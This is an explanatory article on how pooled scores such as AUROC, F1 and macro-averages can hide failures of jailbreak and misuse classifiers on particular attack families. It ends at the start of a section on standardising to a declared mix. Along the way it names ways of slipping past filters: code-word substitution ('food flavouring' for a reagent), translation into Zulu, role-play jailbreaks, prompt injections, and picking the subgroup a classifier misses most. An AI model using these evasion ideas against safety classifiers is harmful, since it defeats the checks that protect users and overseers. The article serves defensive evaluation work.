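# How pooled scores hide failures in jailbreak and misuse classifier evaluations

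## Safety classifiers and the scores used to judge them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier called MTK, which looks for jailbreaks in the internal activity of Meta's chat model Llama-3. On one family of 500 attack prompts, MTK reached an AUROC of 0.918, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught one of the 500 attacks.

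Both numbers are correct. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, not how many harmful prompts it catches at its operating threshold.

### What the classifiers do

Companies that offer chat models to the public add other safeguards to the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists safety classifiers and offline detection of misuse as layers around the model. An input filter checks the user's prompt before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, either whole or piece by piece as the model writes it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, adds a position between the two, where a classifier inspects the model's internal state as the model processes the text. Many of these internal classifiers are linear probes, simple formulas that turn the model's activations into one score. A guard model is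 a separate language model or text classifier that screens the text itself.

Systems don't always refuse a request when a safety classifier fires. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that check both requests and outputs. When one fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model.

A classifier that reads a prompt or an answer in isolation can miss an attack that depends on both. For example, an attacker can tell the model to write "food flavouring" wherever it means a chemical reagent, and the answer then looks innocent without that instruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so the paper also introduces a cascade, in which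 a first stage that needs less compute reads all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a more accurate second stage. Only the second stage can block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on a sensitive topic and a reasoning model then compares the response with a taxonomy of threats.

An offline misuse monitor reviews interactions after they happen and examines more material at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for account-level misuse, because some misuse looks harmless one message at a time. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold may receive deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

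A jailbreak evaluation sends attack prompts to a model, uses a grader to judge the responses, and counts the successes. Wang and colleagues define the grader as a function that takes a response and a harmful goal and returns true or false. They count an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the grader returns true. Cunningham and colleagues used a more elaborate grader for the red-teaming of their own system, in which participants tried to break it. Language models wrote a rubric for each forbidden question, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

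The effect of a mistake depends on the classifier's role. A false alarm from a filter interrupts a legitimate user, and a false alarm from a monitor wastes a reviewer's time. A grader that misses harmful answers makes a defence look stronger than it is.

The inputs these classifiers should catch also differ. In a harmful request, the user openly asks for content that the developer's policy forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce such content despite its safety training, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or adding a string of characters that an optimisation program found. A prompt injection is input meant to override the developer's or user's instructions, often placed in an email, web page or tool output that an AI agent reads during an innocent task.

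### Scores at one threshold

Take a test set of 1,000 prompts, 400 harmful and 600 harmless, and a classifier that flags 350 of them. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Harmless | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 320/400, or 0.80. Medical researchers call this sensitivity, and detection researchers call it the true-positive rate (TPR). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags, here 30/600, or 0.05. Medical researchers usually report specificity instead, which is 1 minus the FPR, or 0.95 here.

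Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, 320/350 or 0.91. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the classifier labels correctly, (320 + 570)/1,000 or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.85

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. The F1 calculation leaves out the 570 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly did not flag.

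Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, so the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts does not affect them. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both rows, so the ratio does affect them. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is run on 100,000 prompts of which only 100 are harmful. It catches 80 of the 100 and also flags 4,995 harmless prompts. Precision drops from 0.91 to under 0.02, and F1 from 0.85 to 0.03. Accuracy rises to 0.95, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score higher, at 0.999. All three scores therefore depend partly on the mix of prompts chosen by the people who assemble the test set.

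### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUROC

Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The table above used a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Below, the same 1,000 prompts are grouped into score bands, with the recall and false-positive rate for a threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
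| 0.75 to 1 | 240 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 80 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 60 | 120 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 20 | 450 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate it produces. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, and the scores alone don't determine where to set it. A common procedure is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate and set the threshold to match. Tehabsim and colleagues run the detector on a set of harmless prompts and use the score that only 5% of them exceed, or 1% in a stricter setting. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The first stage of their cascade only escalates, so they set its threshold low enough to flag the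 vast majority of known attacks and accepted many more false alarms.

Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. In a post on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic calls the benign and low-risk requests it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows all the operating points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. In the example it rises from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.60), then to (0.05, 0.80) and (0.25, 0.95), and ends at (1, 1). AUROC is the area under this curve, here 0.937. It is also the chance that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. The example has 400 × 600 = 240,000 such pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 224,940 of them, counting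 each tie as half, and 224,940/240,000 is again 0.937.

About 0.73 of the 0.937 area lies to the right of a false-positive rate of 0.25, where a filter would stop at least a quarter of all legitimate prompts. The part to the left of 0.05, where a general-purpose filter would have to operate, contributes about 0.03. So AUROC can be high while recall at a usable threshold is close to zero. For example, if every attack prompt in a group scores above 92% of the harmless prompts and below the remaining 8%, the group's AUROC is 0.92, but the classifier catches none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues explain the MTK result in much the same way, saying that the attack prompts rank above most harmless ones but still fall below the threshold.

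Some classifiers, such as a language model that answers only "harmful" or "harmless", have no curve because they produce no score to which different thresholds could be applied. Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie* that each wording of such a model's instructions fixes a single operating point.

### How a test set comes together

Public attack datasets tend to cover only one type of attack or one source of prompts, so researchers combine many of them. Fomin merged 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include 520 direct harmful requests from AdvBench and 1,054 cases from InjecAgent in which a tool's response to an agent contains an attacker's instruction. Fomin also kept about 10,000 of the roughly 224,000 attempts in Mosscap to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The harmless prompts include emails from the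 Enron corpus and general instructions from collections such as Dolly. Fomin capped most sources at 10,000 prompts to keep the computation manageable, but sizes still ranged from 400 to 15,000.

Fomin merged one small dataset into a near-identical larger one, which left 17 datasets for most of the tests. Six are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless, and six contain both classes, although more than 90% of the prompts in two of the mixed datasets are malicious. Prompts in a single-class dataset are labelled by their source, so a prompt from AdvBench counts as harmful because it came from AdvBench. Within a single-class dataset, accuracy equals recall if every prompt is harmful and one minus the false-positive rate if every prompt is harmless. AUROC can't be computed in either case because it compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. A classifier can also raise its score on single-class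 datasets by recognising a prompt's source rather than its content.

Developers' private test sets also mix cases from different sources. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations its investigators supplied, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet seen in production.

A subgroup is any part of a test set that shares a stated property. The source dataset is the easiest property to use because it is already recorded. Attack family, meaning prompts made by the same method, is closer to what a defender wants to know. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish twelve families, with between 19 and 500 prompts each. Wang and colleagues use broader types: jailbreaks written by hand; found by optimisation; written by another language model; disguised through translation, ciphers or decomposition into smaller parts; and spread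 over several turns of conversation. Prompts can also be divided by harm category, as OpenAI does with biology, violence and cybersecurity when it tests its models against known jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in those tests come from an attacker model that was not used in training, so they could be grouped on that basis too. Language and prompt length are other options.

Harmless prompts also need to be divided into groups. Tehabsim and colleagues use harmless prompts that include tidy written instructions, messages from real users, and prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. There is no reason to expect the same false-positive rate on all of them.

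These divisions overlap. A question about nerve agents, translated into Zulu to evade a filter, belongs to one subgroup by harm category, another by language and a third by attack family.

### Pooled scores and macro-averages

A pooled score is one metric computed over all test items together, regardless of subgroup. Every score in the invented example so far is pooled. Now suppose its 400 harmful prompts divide as follows.

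| Subgroup | Prompts | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |
| Prompt injections | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| All harmful prompts | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |

Pooled recall is an average of the subgroup recalls, weighted by subgroup size. The macro-average weights them equally: (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10)/3, or 0.53. OpenAI uses macro-averages of this kind for its cybersecurity safety scores, taken over several sources of production chats and of synthetic agent tasks. In machine learning, "macro-F1" often means the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, rather than a mean over subgroups.

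A macro-average depends on how the evaluator divides the prompts into subgroups, though not on how many prompts each subgroup contains. If the evaluator splits the direct requests into three harm categories, each with a recall of 0.90, the macro-average rises from 0.53 to 0.68 even though the classifier has not changed.

Pooling affects AUROC differently from recall because AUROC compares pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair can come from different subgroups. In Fomin's collection, 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so they have no AUROC to include in a macro-average. Their prompts count toward the pooled AUROC only when paired with prompts from other datasets, such as a jailbreak from one source with an Enron email from another.

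## How an average stays high while one subgroup fails

Pooled recall can be written as a sum. If subgroup k makes up a share w_k of the harmful prompts, and the classifier flags a fraction r_k of that subgroup, then

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_K r_K = Σ w_k r_k

where the shares add up to 1. In the invented example, direct requests make up 75% of the harmful prompts, role-play jailbreaks 20% and prompt injections 5%, so R = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.80. If the classifier caught every injection instead of a tenth of them, R would rise only to 0.845.

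### The lowest recall a pooled figure allows

Anyone who knows the pooled recall and a subgroup's share can work out how badly the classifier might be doing on that subgroup. Call the share w, the recall on the subgroup r, and the recall on all other harmful prompts s. Then R = w r + (1 − w) s, which rearranges to

r = (R − (1 − w) s) / w

For a given R, r is lowest when the classifier catches everything outside the subgroup, so that s = 1. Recall can't be negative, so the lowest possible value is

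r_min = max(0, (R − (1 − w)) / w)

The masking bound is the lowest recall a subgroup can have, given the pooled recall and the subgroup's share of the harmful prompts. A classifier with 95% pooled recall misses 5% of the harmful prompts, and all of those misses could fall in one attack family. If that family makes up 5% of the harmful prompts, the classifier may miss every prompt in it. If it makes up 10%, recall on it may be as low as 50%.

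| Subgroup's share of harmful prompts | Lowest recall if R = 90% | Lowest recall if R = 95% | Lowest recall if R = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

Social scientists have long used the same formula to study voting. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, trace it to a 1953 article by Duncan and Davis. A researcher may know a precinct's turnout and its racial make-up, but not the turnout of each racial group. King and colleagues discuss one precinct where 88% of voting-age residents were black and overall turnout was 19%. Black turnout must have been between roughly 7% and 21%, but white turnout could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

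The bound needs no assumptions, but *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) notes that it generally leaves a wide range of possible values. A low bound is therefore not evidence that a classifier fails on a small subgroup. In the invented example, the bound for role-play jailbreaks is 0, but the actual recall is 0.60.

The formula also requires evaluators to name the subgroup first. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) instead considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the data. It estimates the expected loss for each combination of chosen attributes, such as prompt length, then averages it over the share of the data where it is highest. If any set of prompts may count as a subpopulation and each miss counts as a loss of 1, the result is the masking bound again.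 Restricting subpopulations to chosen attributes usually gives a lower worst-case loss, because the misses must then have something observable in common.

Li and colleagues also start from an acceptable loss and find the smallest share at which every subpopulation meets it. Suppose pooled recall is 95% and the developer wants at least 80% on every subgroup. The pooled figure alone guarantees this only for subgroups that contain at least a quarter of the harmful prompts.

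### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is a weighted average too, with the harmful and harmless classes as its two subgroups. If p is the share of harmful prompts in the test set,

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

If 5% of the prompts in a test set are harmful and a classifier has 40% recall and 99% specificity, its accuracy is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.99, or 96.05%, even though it misses 60% of the harmful prompts. If half the prompts were harmful, its accuracy would be 69.5%.

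Some developers of guard models prefer F1 for this reason. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language guard model, uses F1 because accuracy can mislead when the classes are unbalanced. F1 stops a large harmless class from inflating the score, but it still uses recall pooled across all harmful inputs. The classifier in the invented example misses 18 of 20 prompt injections, and if it missed all 20, its F1 would fall only from 0.853 to 0.850.

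*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to find rare documents, compares recall on subgroups that were absent from the initial labelled examples with recall on subgroups that were present, because a high average can hide a failing subgroup. It also reports F1, because a classifier could raise its recall on every subgroup by flagging more documents.

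### Where the weights come from

The weights in a pooled score usually reflect how many prompts were available and where the evaluator stopped sampling. In Fomin's collection, password-extraction attempts outnumber the 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset by 25 to 1. Without the cap on dataset size, the ratio would have been about 560 to 1. Neither ratio reflects how dangerous the prompts are or how often a deployed model receives them. Fomin warns that results can be too optimistic or too pessimistic when the datasets don't represent production traffic.

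Fomin tested a linear probe on each dataset after training it on all the others. The probe caught 42.8% of the HarmBench requests, while its average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was 81.8%. If it had caught none of them, the weighted average would have dropped by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The same thing happens in medical imaging. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) warns that larger subsets can dominate a measure computed over a whole test set. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses "hidden stratification" to describe data that contains unrecognised subsets, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones. An evaluator can't correct a subset's weight in the average until someone has labelled it.

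### What a macro-average repairs

A macro-average gives each of K subgroups a weight of 1/K. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses the mean F1 over seven harm categories as its main metric because an average weighted by volume would hide poor performance on the rare ones. Macro-averaging does make such failures easier to see. If the classifier caught no HarmBench requests, Fomin's average would drop by 2.5 points with macro-averaging instead of 0.2.

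The masking bound still applies to a macro-average, where each of the K subgroups has weight w = 1/K. A macro-average recall of 95% over 20 subgroups is compatible with zero recall on one of them, and seven subgroups average 0.86 if six score perfectly and one scores zero. Fomin reports a macro-average accuracy of 80.6%, close to the weighted average of 81.8%, and takes this as confirmation that large datasets don't dominate the result. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the classifier does about equally well on every dataset. It scores 42.8% on HarmBench, which a reader would not expect from either average.

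A macro-average also can't show failures inside a subgroup. Fomin puts HarmBench in the same category as AdvBench, where the probe caught 90.8% of the requests. The plain mean of the two is 66.8%, which is far from both. Among indirect prompt injections, the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent but was only about 63% accurate on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Fomin found more variation within attack categories than between them, so a table of category averages would leave out most of that variation.

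Equal weights are also a choice, and a different choice can reverse which of two classifiers looks better.

### Averages of F1 scores over benchmarks

Papers on guard models often compute F1 on each of several benchmarks and then average the scores. *GuardReasoner* (2025) weights them by sample count, and *ConsisGuard* (2026) adopted the method from it. *RealGuard* (2026) also weights by sample count, and gives these figures for Llama Guard 3-8B, a guard model from Meta, when it judges whether responses are harmful:

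| Benchmark | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 90.4 |
| HarmBench | 84.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 70.7 |
| BeaverTails | 67.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 44.9 |
| Average weighted by sample count | 65.1 |

The plain mean of the five scores is 71.7, so the choice of weights alone changes the overall score by more than six points. A plain mean can also hide a low score. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), Llama Guard 3-8B has a mean F1 of 76.2 over six sets of prompts, with 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests and 53.8 on ToxicChat.

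The more benchmarks an average covers, the less each one affects it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard model for text, images, video and audio on 24 benchmarks of harmful prompts. The larger version of the model averages 86.4, but scores 45.4 on MuTox, an audio benchmark, and 57.9 on SafeSora, which pairs text with video. All of these papers print the individual scores, but a reader who sees only the average can't find the weak ones.

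Benchmarks also differ in their share of harmful prompts, p, which affects F1. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.18 on a benchmark with 10% harmful prompts, 0.67 with 50% and 0.95 with 90%. An average over benchmarks with different shares therefore combines scores that aren't directly comparable, and a benchmark made up almost entirely of harmful prompts can raise the average without testing whether the classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

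### Attackers choose the subgroup

The evaluator sets the weights in all these averages, but in deployment they depend on which prompts an attacker sends. If an attacker draws a fraction q_k of prompts from subgroup k, the expected recall is Σ q_k r_k. An attacker who knows the recalls will send every prompt from the subgroup with the lowest recall, which reduces the expected recall to min r_k. In the invented example, that is 0.10, compared with a pooled recall of 0.80 and a macro-average of 0.53.

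This argument for worst-subgroup recall comes from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model fail. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) criticises papers that list a defence's error rates under many attacks and call the defence strong because most of the rates are low. His hypothetical table has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%, with a mean of 38%, but an attacker would use the attack with the 99% rate.

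Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that evaluators should assume, as cryptographers do, that attackers know how the defence works, and should design attacks against that particular defence. They also point out that random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

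Worst-subgroup recall can also overstate how well a classifier resists attack, because an attacker can choose a different method for each request. In another of Goodfellow's examples, there are two inputs, and each of two attacks works on a different one. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on both inputs. He proposes counting a defence as having failed on an input if any of the attacks works. For a safety classifier, this would mean rewriting the same harmful requests in the style of every attack family, and counting a request as caught only if the classifier flags every version.

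The minimum also covers only attacks that the evaluator thought to include. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes prompt-injection tests on agents built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it. These figures measure how often the model itself was hijacked, but classifiers are probably vulnerable to new attacks too.

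### When the minimum is too pessimistic

An attacker who doesn't know which subgroup the classifier misses most, and picks one at random, is caught at the macro-average rate. How much protection this gives depends on how easily the attacker can try again. In the invented example, an attacker who sends one prompt of each type has a 95% chance of getting at least one past the classifier (1 − 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.10, if the outcomes are independent). CAISI found that average success over five injection tasks rose from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times.

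Goodfellow accepts that limited time, lack of access to the model or the threat of an account ban can make it harder to try many attacks. Bans don't stop someone from testing attacks on a private copy, so they should protect a closed classifier better than one whose weights anyone can download.

The minimum also weights all harms equally. CAISI's five tasks range from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Stealing data had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because the damage would be much greater. One way to account for severity is to assign each subgroup a severity h_k and find the subgroup with the largest (1 − r_k) × h_k. If a missed request for bioweapon instructions has a severity of 100 and a missed insult has a severity of 1, then 90% recall on bioweapons gives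 10 and 10% recall on insults gives 0.9, so the bioweapons category needs attention first despite its much higher recall.

Any particular number for severity is hard to defend. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a prompt classifier, uses four risk tiers instead. The top tier, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has zero tolerance for harmful requests. An evaluator could also use tiers and report the lowest recall within each one.

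Other layers of defence may catch what a classifier misses. Suppose an input filter misses 90% of prompt injections, and an output filter that reads every answer misses 5% of the attacks that reach it. Only 4.5% of the injections get past both. But if both filters tend to miss the same kinds of attack, the output filter will miss far more than 5% of what reaches it.

Which prompts each layer receives also matters. HaloGuard is meant as a first layer, and an application can send its low-confidence cases to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. This escalation misses harmful prompts that HaloGuard confidently labels safe. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade has the same limitation, since its second stage reads only what the first stage escalates. The relevant figure for a layered system is therefore the worst-subgroup recall of all the layers together.

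A further reason for caution is that the lowest of many recalls, each measured on a small sample, will be low partly by chance.

### When the average is the right figure

The average false-positive rate is the right basis for estimating how much work false alarms will cause, because people who send harmless prompts aren't choosing them to set off the monitor. Suppose a monitor reads a million harmless conversations a day, of which 900,000 are everyday conversations with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 100,000 are about computer security, with a rate of 2%. Reviewers will receive 900 + 2,000 = 2,900 false alarms a day. Applying the worst subgroup's rate to all the traffic would give an estimate of 20,000.

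Averages are also suitable for measuring misuse by people who ask openly and don't adapt when the classifier stops them. If a service receives n_k harmful prompts of type k and the classifier catches a fraction r_k of them, it will miss about Σ n_k (1 − r_k) prompts in total. Multiplying each term by the severity of that type before summing gives an estimate of the harm.

These calculations need weights that match real traffic. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) weights each class's F1 score by the size of the class, because harmless queries are more common in real use and excessive filtering makes a service less usable. This is reasonable if the test set has roughly the same class mix as the service. If it doesn't, a developer can correct the average by reweighting the subgroup recalls, but not if they have only the pooled score. If harmful traffic were 98% direct requests, 1.5% role-play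 jailbreaks and 0.5% prompt injections, the classifier in the invented example would have a recall of 0.89 instead of 0.80.

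## When pooling reverses a comparison: Simpson's paradox

When two classifiers are tested on different mixes of prompts, one can have higher recall than the other on every subgroup but lower recall on the pooled data. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it more broadly, as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations.

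Karl Pearson described an effect of this kind in 1899 and Udny Yule another in 1903, but the name comes from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper on contingency tables. In all three papers, the association disappeared when the groups were pooled but did not reverse. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Cohen and Nagel with first noting a full reversal, in 1934.

### The kidney stone data

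In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared several ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83%. Dividing the patients by stone size reverses the comparison.

| | Open surgery | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy |
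|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones. It looks worse overall because 75% of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of the patients who had the other procedure.

A reversal requires a confounder, which here is a variable related to both the outcome and the treatment a patient received. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute the reversal to an overlooked, unevenly allocated confounder. The confounder must also be strongly enough related to the outcome. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* notes that success rates differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones, but by only 5 between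 the two treatments. The two treatments' ranges of success rates must also overlap. If open surgery had done better on large stones than the other procedure did on small ones, no mix of patients could have reversed the order.

### Two guards tested on different prompts

Suppose two developers each test a guard model on 1,000 harmful prompts of their own. The counts are invented.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
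|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Jailbreaks | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All harmful prompts | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Guard A catches more of both kinds of prompt, yet its pooled recall is 21 points lower. To see where the 21 points come from, write w_Ak for subgroup k's share of guard A's test set and r_Ak for guard A's recall on it, and likewise for B. Then

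R_A − R_B = Σ w_Ak (r_Ak − r_Bk) + Σ (w_Ak − w_Bk) r_Bk

The sum containing r_Ak − r_Bk measures the difference in performance and equals 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09 in A's favour. The sum containing w_Ak − w_Bk measures the difference in mix and equals −0.6 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = −0.30, which more than cancels A's advantage.

### Why a shared test set prevents the reversal

If both guards face the same prompts, each subgroup has the same weight w_k for both. The mix term is then zero, which leaves

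R_A − R_B = Σ w_k (r_Ak − r_Bk)

No weight is negative, so if A has higher recall on every subgroup, the sum must be positive and A's pooled recall must also be higher. The same proof works for the false-positive rate, computed on harmless prompts only, and for accuracy, computed on all prompts. On a shared test set, a pooled score can still hide a failure, but it can't reverse an advantage that holds in every subgroup.

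Two different test sets with the same proportions of direct requests and jailbreaks protect against reversals less well than a shared test set. *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (Fenton, Neil and Constantinou, 2015) describes a hypothetical trial in which 200 men and 200 women take a drug and the same numbers take a placebo. The drug does better than the placebo among men, 72% to 58%, and among women, 54% to 46%. But most of the people who took the drug were young, and when each sex is also divided by age, the drug does 10 points worse in all four groups. Matched test sets could hide a similar problem if, for example, one developer's jailbreaks were much longer than the other's. A shared test set avoids this because both guards receive every prompt, so even unrecorded properties have the same distribution for both.

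Testing both guards on the same prompts also protects against a split chosen to produce a reversal. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes a litigant who looks for the division of the data that most strongly reverses the pooled result, then thinks of a description for the groups. With separate test sets, a developer could use such a split to make a competitor's guard look worse. If A has higher pooled recall on shared prompts, no division of those prompts can give B higher recall in every group.

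The proof does not cover guards that each win on some subgroups. Their pooled ranking depends on the subgroup mix even when they share a test set, and this situation is common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of general-purpose language models whose overall accuracy on English benchmarks differed by at most 5 points. The median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median gap within categories ranged from 4 to slightly over 5 points, depending on how the items were categorised.

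### Where pooled recall can still reverse

Readers often compare scores from different papers, but even papers that draw on the same public datasets can mix them in different proportions. For example, a pooled score on Fomin's capped collection would weight the datasets very differently from a pooled score on the same datasets without the cap.

Live traffic can differ between systems if a company routes it by risk, just as kidney patients differed between treatments because surgeons tended to use open surgery for large stones. If a company sends its most suspicious accounts to its strictest guard, that guard will get the hardest cases and may have the lowest pooled recall. The second stage of a cascade is in a similar position. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) treats the evaluation of language models from usage logs as a causal problem because the choice of model is confounded, and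 combines the logs with data from randomised experiments.

Even with a shared test set, two guards are scored on different prompts if some prompts are dropped for only one of them. Suppose guards A and B, with the same subgroup recalls as before, are tested on 500 direct requests and 500 jailbreaks. Guard A processes every prompt and catches 725, or 72.5%. Guard B times out on 400 long jailbreaks, which the evaluator excludes. It catches 450 of the direct requests and 40 of the remaining 100 jailbreaks, so its reported recall is 490/600, or 82%. If the deployed system lets a prompt through whenever the guard times out, guard B's actual recall is 490/1,000, or 49%.

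A grader's refusals can create the same kind of gap. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which compares defences against jailbreaks, the main grader refused to assess 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these, 197 came from one type of attack, and 152 of those attacks had succeeded. None of the 197 involved the guard model, because it had blocked almost every prompt before a response reached the grader. Counting refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success against each of the other defences by 7 to 9 points, making them look closer to the guard model than they were.

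### Precision and F1 can reverse on shared prompts

On a shared test set, recall has the same denominator for every classifier. The denominator of precision is the number of prompts the classifier flags, so the weights in pooled precision depend on the classifier. We can see this by counting how many flags are correct for two new guards, C and D.

| | Guard C | Guard D |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests and ordinary questions | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
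| Jailbreaks and harmless role-play | 270 of 900 (30%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| All flagged prompts | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 835 of 1,000 (83.5%) |

Guard C has higher precision than Guard D in both subgroups but much lower precision overall. The pooled figure is arguably the better guide here. If each subgroup contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, D catches 42% of all harmful prompts and flags 8% of harmless ones, while C catches 18% and flags 32%. But D catches only 25 of the 1,000 jailbreaks, which precision does not show, whether pooled or split by subgroup. Recall and the false-positive rate for each subgroup would show it.

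F1 has the same weakness. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × caught / (flagged + harmful)

where "caught" is the number of harmful prompts flagged, "flagged" is the number of prompts flagged in total, and "harmful" is the number of harmful prompts in the test set. The next example has 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in each subgroup.

| | Guard X: caught / false alarms | Guard X: F1 | Guard Y: caught / false alarms | Guard Y: F1 |
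|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 80 / 0 | 0.889 | 100 / 26 | 0.885 |
| Jailbreaks | 100 / 800 | 0.200 | 10 / 0 | 0.182 |
| Pooled | 180 / 800 | 0.305 | 110 / 26 | 0.655 |

X has a slightly higher F1 score on each subgroup but a much lower one when the counts are pooled, because pooling combines its 800 false alarms on jailbreak-like prompts with its good result on direct requests. The mean of the two subgroup F1 scores still favours X, 0.544 to 0.533. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) examines this conflict and warns that training a language model to improve average performance can worsen aggregate performance.

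If one guard has a higher F1 than another on every benchmark, it also has a higher average F1 when both averages use the same fixed weights, as in many guard-model papers. F1 calculated from the combined counts can reverse that ranking. So can AUROC, even when both guards are tested on the same prompts, because it also compares prompts from different subgroups.

### Standardising to a declared mix

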